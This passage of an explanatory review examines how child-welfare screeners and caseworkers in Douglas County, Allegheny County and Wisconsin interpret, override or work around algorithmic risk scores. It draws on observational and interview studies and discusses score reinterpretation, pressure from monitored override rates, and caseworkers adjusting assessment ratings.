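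Some of these explanations were good reasons to depart from the score. Teams justified four screen-outs by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules let staff address a new concern within an open assessment, so a second investigation might have added little even if the score was accurate. In another case, the old allegations were about a biological parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight, and the child now lived part-time with a step-parent.

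Other explanations were based on mistakes about the model. Staff expected high scores when parents had criminal records, but the Douglas County model didn't use those records. One worker attributed a low score to the family having only one drink-driving charge on record. The charge hadn't affected the score, though the worker was right that the score couldn't reflect the recent divorce and drinking described in the new report.

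Staff also raised the objection only when they disagreed with a score, though relying too heavily on old records is a problem even when they agree with the result. They may sometimes have chosen the objection to fit a decision they had already made. A more charitable explanation is that a busy team has no reason to discuss a score that doesn't change its decision.

### The two decisions that changed

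In the first of the two cases where a high score changed the decision, the report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to screen it out. The score was 16. One worker then returned to the child's cuts, which had made the decision seem close. A colleague said the cuts could have come from scratching. The first worker replied that they couldn't rule out abuse from the report, and the team reversed its decision.

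The second referral alleged sexual abuse. The team planned to screen it out because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, one worker said they were uncomfortable screening it out and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

In both cases, someone took the score as a reason to reopen a question that the evidence had left unsettled, though the score added no information about the alleged incident. Both changes were towards more scrutiny, which fits tentative evidence from the county's trial that workers worried more about missing a dangerous case than about investigating a safe one.

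Teams changed their decision in two of 207 referrals, about 1%, but that understates how often staff responded to scores, because some referrals had no score. Eiermann and colleagues don't report how many had one. If half did, the rate would be about 2%. It would be higher among referrals where the score and the team disagreed, the only ones where a score could reverse a decision. The count also leaves out undecided teams that chose to investigate after seeing a high score, since they had no earlier decision to change.

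The researchers also found no significant relationship between scores and screen-ins. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a screen-in by about 0.98. Over ten points, the margin of error for this multiplier runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.8, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. A stronger test would compare the relationship between teams with and without access to scores. The relationship could also be flat because many high-scoring families already had open cases, as in the larger Colorado trial.

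### Ignoring a score and reinterpreting it

Ignoring a score means deciding without using it, while reinterpreting it means taking it as information about something other than the child's present danger. In Douglas County, staff often treated the score as a measure of a family's past contact with public agencies. Both responses can lead to the same decision, so they can't be told apart from a county's records.

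Ignoring a score and reading it as a measure of past contact should lead to different behaviour when the score is surprising. Suppose two families score 19, one with 29 past referrals and the other with none. A worker who ignores scores will respond to both the same way, while one who thinks the score measures past contact will dismiss the first but should be puzzled by the second, and might look for something the team has missed. By this test, the worker who saw a 15, heard that the family had little history and stuck with 8 was closer to ignoring the score than reinterpreting it.

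Staff who interpret the score as a count of a family's past contacts with child protection are partly correct. *Better Together?* reports a trial in which about 71% of the children had a family history with child protection. The other 29% had no such history but differed in other information the model used, so the score reflected more than past contacts.

A team that has already read a family's history has reason to discount the score, because giving full weight to both could count the same facts twice. But past contact with child welfare helps predict what happens next. A Douglas County worker who dismissed every score of 20 as old history would see no removal in about 65 of 100 cases, and could easily conclude that this was right. Yet these children were at least seven times as likely to enter foster care as children with scores below 9.

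### How Allegheny staff worked out what the score meant

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff in Allegheny County worked with the AFST after about five years of using it. The researchers interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. They saw screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and saw two supervisors make 14 decisions.

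The county publishes detailed documents about the model but deliberately told its own staff little about how it works. The tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who knew this would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. One screener asked an interviewer which facts the model used, and another compared relying on it to religious faith.

Staff therefore investigated the tool themselves. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and sometimes ran the same referral with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their conclusions were often close to the truth:

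| Common belief among staff | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | Correct |
| More contact with public services raises it | Partly correct: substance abuse records raised it, some other mental-health records lowered it, and benefit records no longer counted |
| More people on a report raise it | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but a larger number of children lowered it |
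| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Incorrect since 2018, when the model began using broad types of allegation |

Even the mistake about children is understandable, since a referral with more children has more chances of one high score.

These beliefs affected how staff used the tool. When they thought repeated calls from feuding parents had raised a score, they gave it less weight. One worker limited the types of allegation they entered for fear of raising the score unfairly, so withholding information about the tool from staff didn't entirely prevent the behaviour the county feared. The lack of information also made errors harder to interpret. A supervisor who saw a score drop from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs had no way to find out why, and experiences like this made some staff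 distrust the tool.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* summarises an article that presents the AFST as a success for human-centred design. The centre also helped develop the Douglas County tool. This account and Allegheny staff's complaints can both be partly true, because a county can get people to use a tool every day without helping them understand it.

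### Two years ahead or today

Screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, and some staff in the study by Kawakami and colleagues thought the AFST's two-year prediction was the wrong basis for a screening decision. Others were willing to consider it but didn't know how. Nobody had told them, for example, how much weight to give a score of 19 when a call suggested no immediate danger.

One supervisor said that a 15- or 16-year-old's records might produce a high score when the only complaint was truancy. Another worker objected that contact with the agency makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. That worker also doubted that the tool was finding families the agency would otherwise miss, because the agency already knows about families it investigates after every call.

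Staff also went against scores because of what they knew about a particular family. In one case, a score seemed high mainly because of a father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff screened in the referral because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. Such knowledge helps explain how screeners could override faulty scores without knowing they were faulty. The worker whom GroupLens quotes from the interviews about race reasoned similarly in setting aside an old prison term.

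Staff found the score more useful when they were unsure. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said it helped them decide close cases, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Another found it helpful for reports of dirty homes, where the screener might be judging a family's values instead of a child's safety. But like the Douglas County teams, the staff struggled with scores in the middle of the range and generally disregarded them.

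### Pressure to agree

Allegheny County DHS (2024) says screeners always have discretion over how to use the score, but some staff felt they had less. They knew that analysts met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the default of investigating high-risk families, and they believed they had overridden it too often in some months, though nobody had told them what rate was acceptable.

Some staff said that, as a result, they occasionally investigated a family against their own judgement. They also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious, and several thought that the people who read their comments mainly explained why the score was right. Agreeing with the score could also cause problems. Investigators complained to one supervisor about cases that seemed not to need a visit, and because investigators don't see the AFST score, the supervisor couldn't easily explain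 the decision.

When managers watch overrides closely, a worker can follow a score without believing it, so a low override rate could partly reflect that monitoring.

### Changing the inputs

Staff who think a formula misses something can also change what they enter into it. Saxena and Guha saw this at a Wisconsin agency that works with families after an investigation has confirmed maltreatment. They observed 80 team meetings over two years and interviewed 20 people, mostly experienced staff.

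Caseworkers there rate foster children on 104 items, using an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's needs and plan care. The state also uses it to recommend mental-health services, choose the level of foster care, and set payments to foster parents. Unlike the AFST, the assessment depends heavily on caseworkers' own ratings.

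The ratings cover a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, but staff often need to plan for what might happen next. One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The form had no place for problems that staff expected, so they changed the ratings in advance. Caseworkers also exaggerated needs to get foster parents enough money to keep a child, because good foster homes were scarce and another move could harm the child.

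These changes helped some families but made the records less accurate. Some children were sent to therapy they didn't need, and any predictive model later built from the ratings would use numbers that caseworkers had chosen partly for their effect on payments. A programme director denied that this was gaming and said staff were interpreting the tool as they would any other policy.

The agency handled uncertainty differently with 7ei, a tool it designed itself. Teams discuss and score seven aspects of a child's trauma, relationships and care, then track how the scores change. If a child's ability to cope with distress seems to be worsening, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on next steps. The tool doesn't predict an outcome, so a worrying score leads to more discussion instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. Saxena and Guha report that 7ei improved decisions and outcomes,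 but they had no comparison group, so this is mainly evidence that staff found it useful.

### What people say and what they do

One Allegheny screener said in an interview that the AFST had never changed their recommendation. While the researchers watched, the same screener saw a high score and switched from screening a referral out to screening it in, saying the score made this necessary, although it was below the level at which the county's default applied. If the researchers had relied on the interview alone, they would have recorded this screener as uninfluenced by the score.

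Recordings from Douglas County let researchers hear a team reach a view, learn the score, and then keep or change its decision, without relying on anyone's memory of the order. Researchers could also notice habits that workers might not report in an interview, such as never questioning a score they agreed with.

The recordings of the Douglas County teams capture only what people said aloud. A worker might lean towards investigating after seeing a score of 18 without mentioning the score. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, and talked about it at least once, so staff might have avoided criticising managers. In confidential interviews, by contrast, several staff in Allegheny County described pressure from management. The Douglas County researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting but couldn't follow them from one meeting to another, so a few talkative people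 may have supplied many of the explanations.

Eiermann and colleagues found no organised or principled resistance to the tool, whereas several judges in the interview studies defended their authority against their tools. Caseworkers may differ from judges because they have less status and shorter careers, or because their tool was too new to seem threatening. Since the recordings, the county has updated the tool, teams have started meeting online at least part of the time, and overall screen-in rates have fallen, so staff there may now respond differently. Eiermann and colleagues thank the county's human services director for comments on drafts, so the agency they studied had some input into the paper.

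About five years after the AFST was introduced, Allegheny staff still puzzled over mid-range scores and blamed high ones on old records, which suggests that some of these reactions can last. But the staff also thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had grown used to it and partly because they had given up on changing it. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, moved back towards their old habits. The monthly reviews of overrides may explain some of the difference, although the Allegheny account rests on what a few people at one agency remembered.
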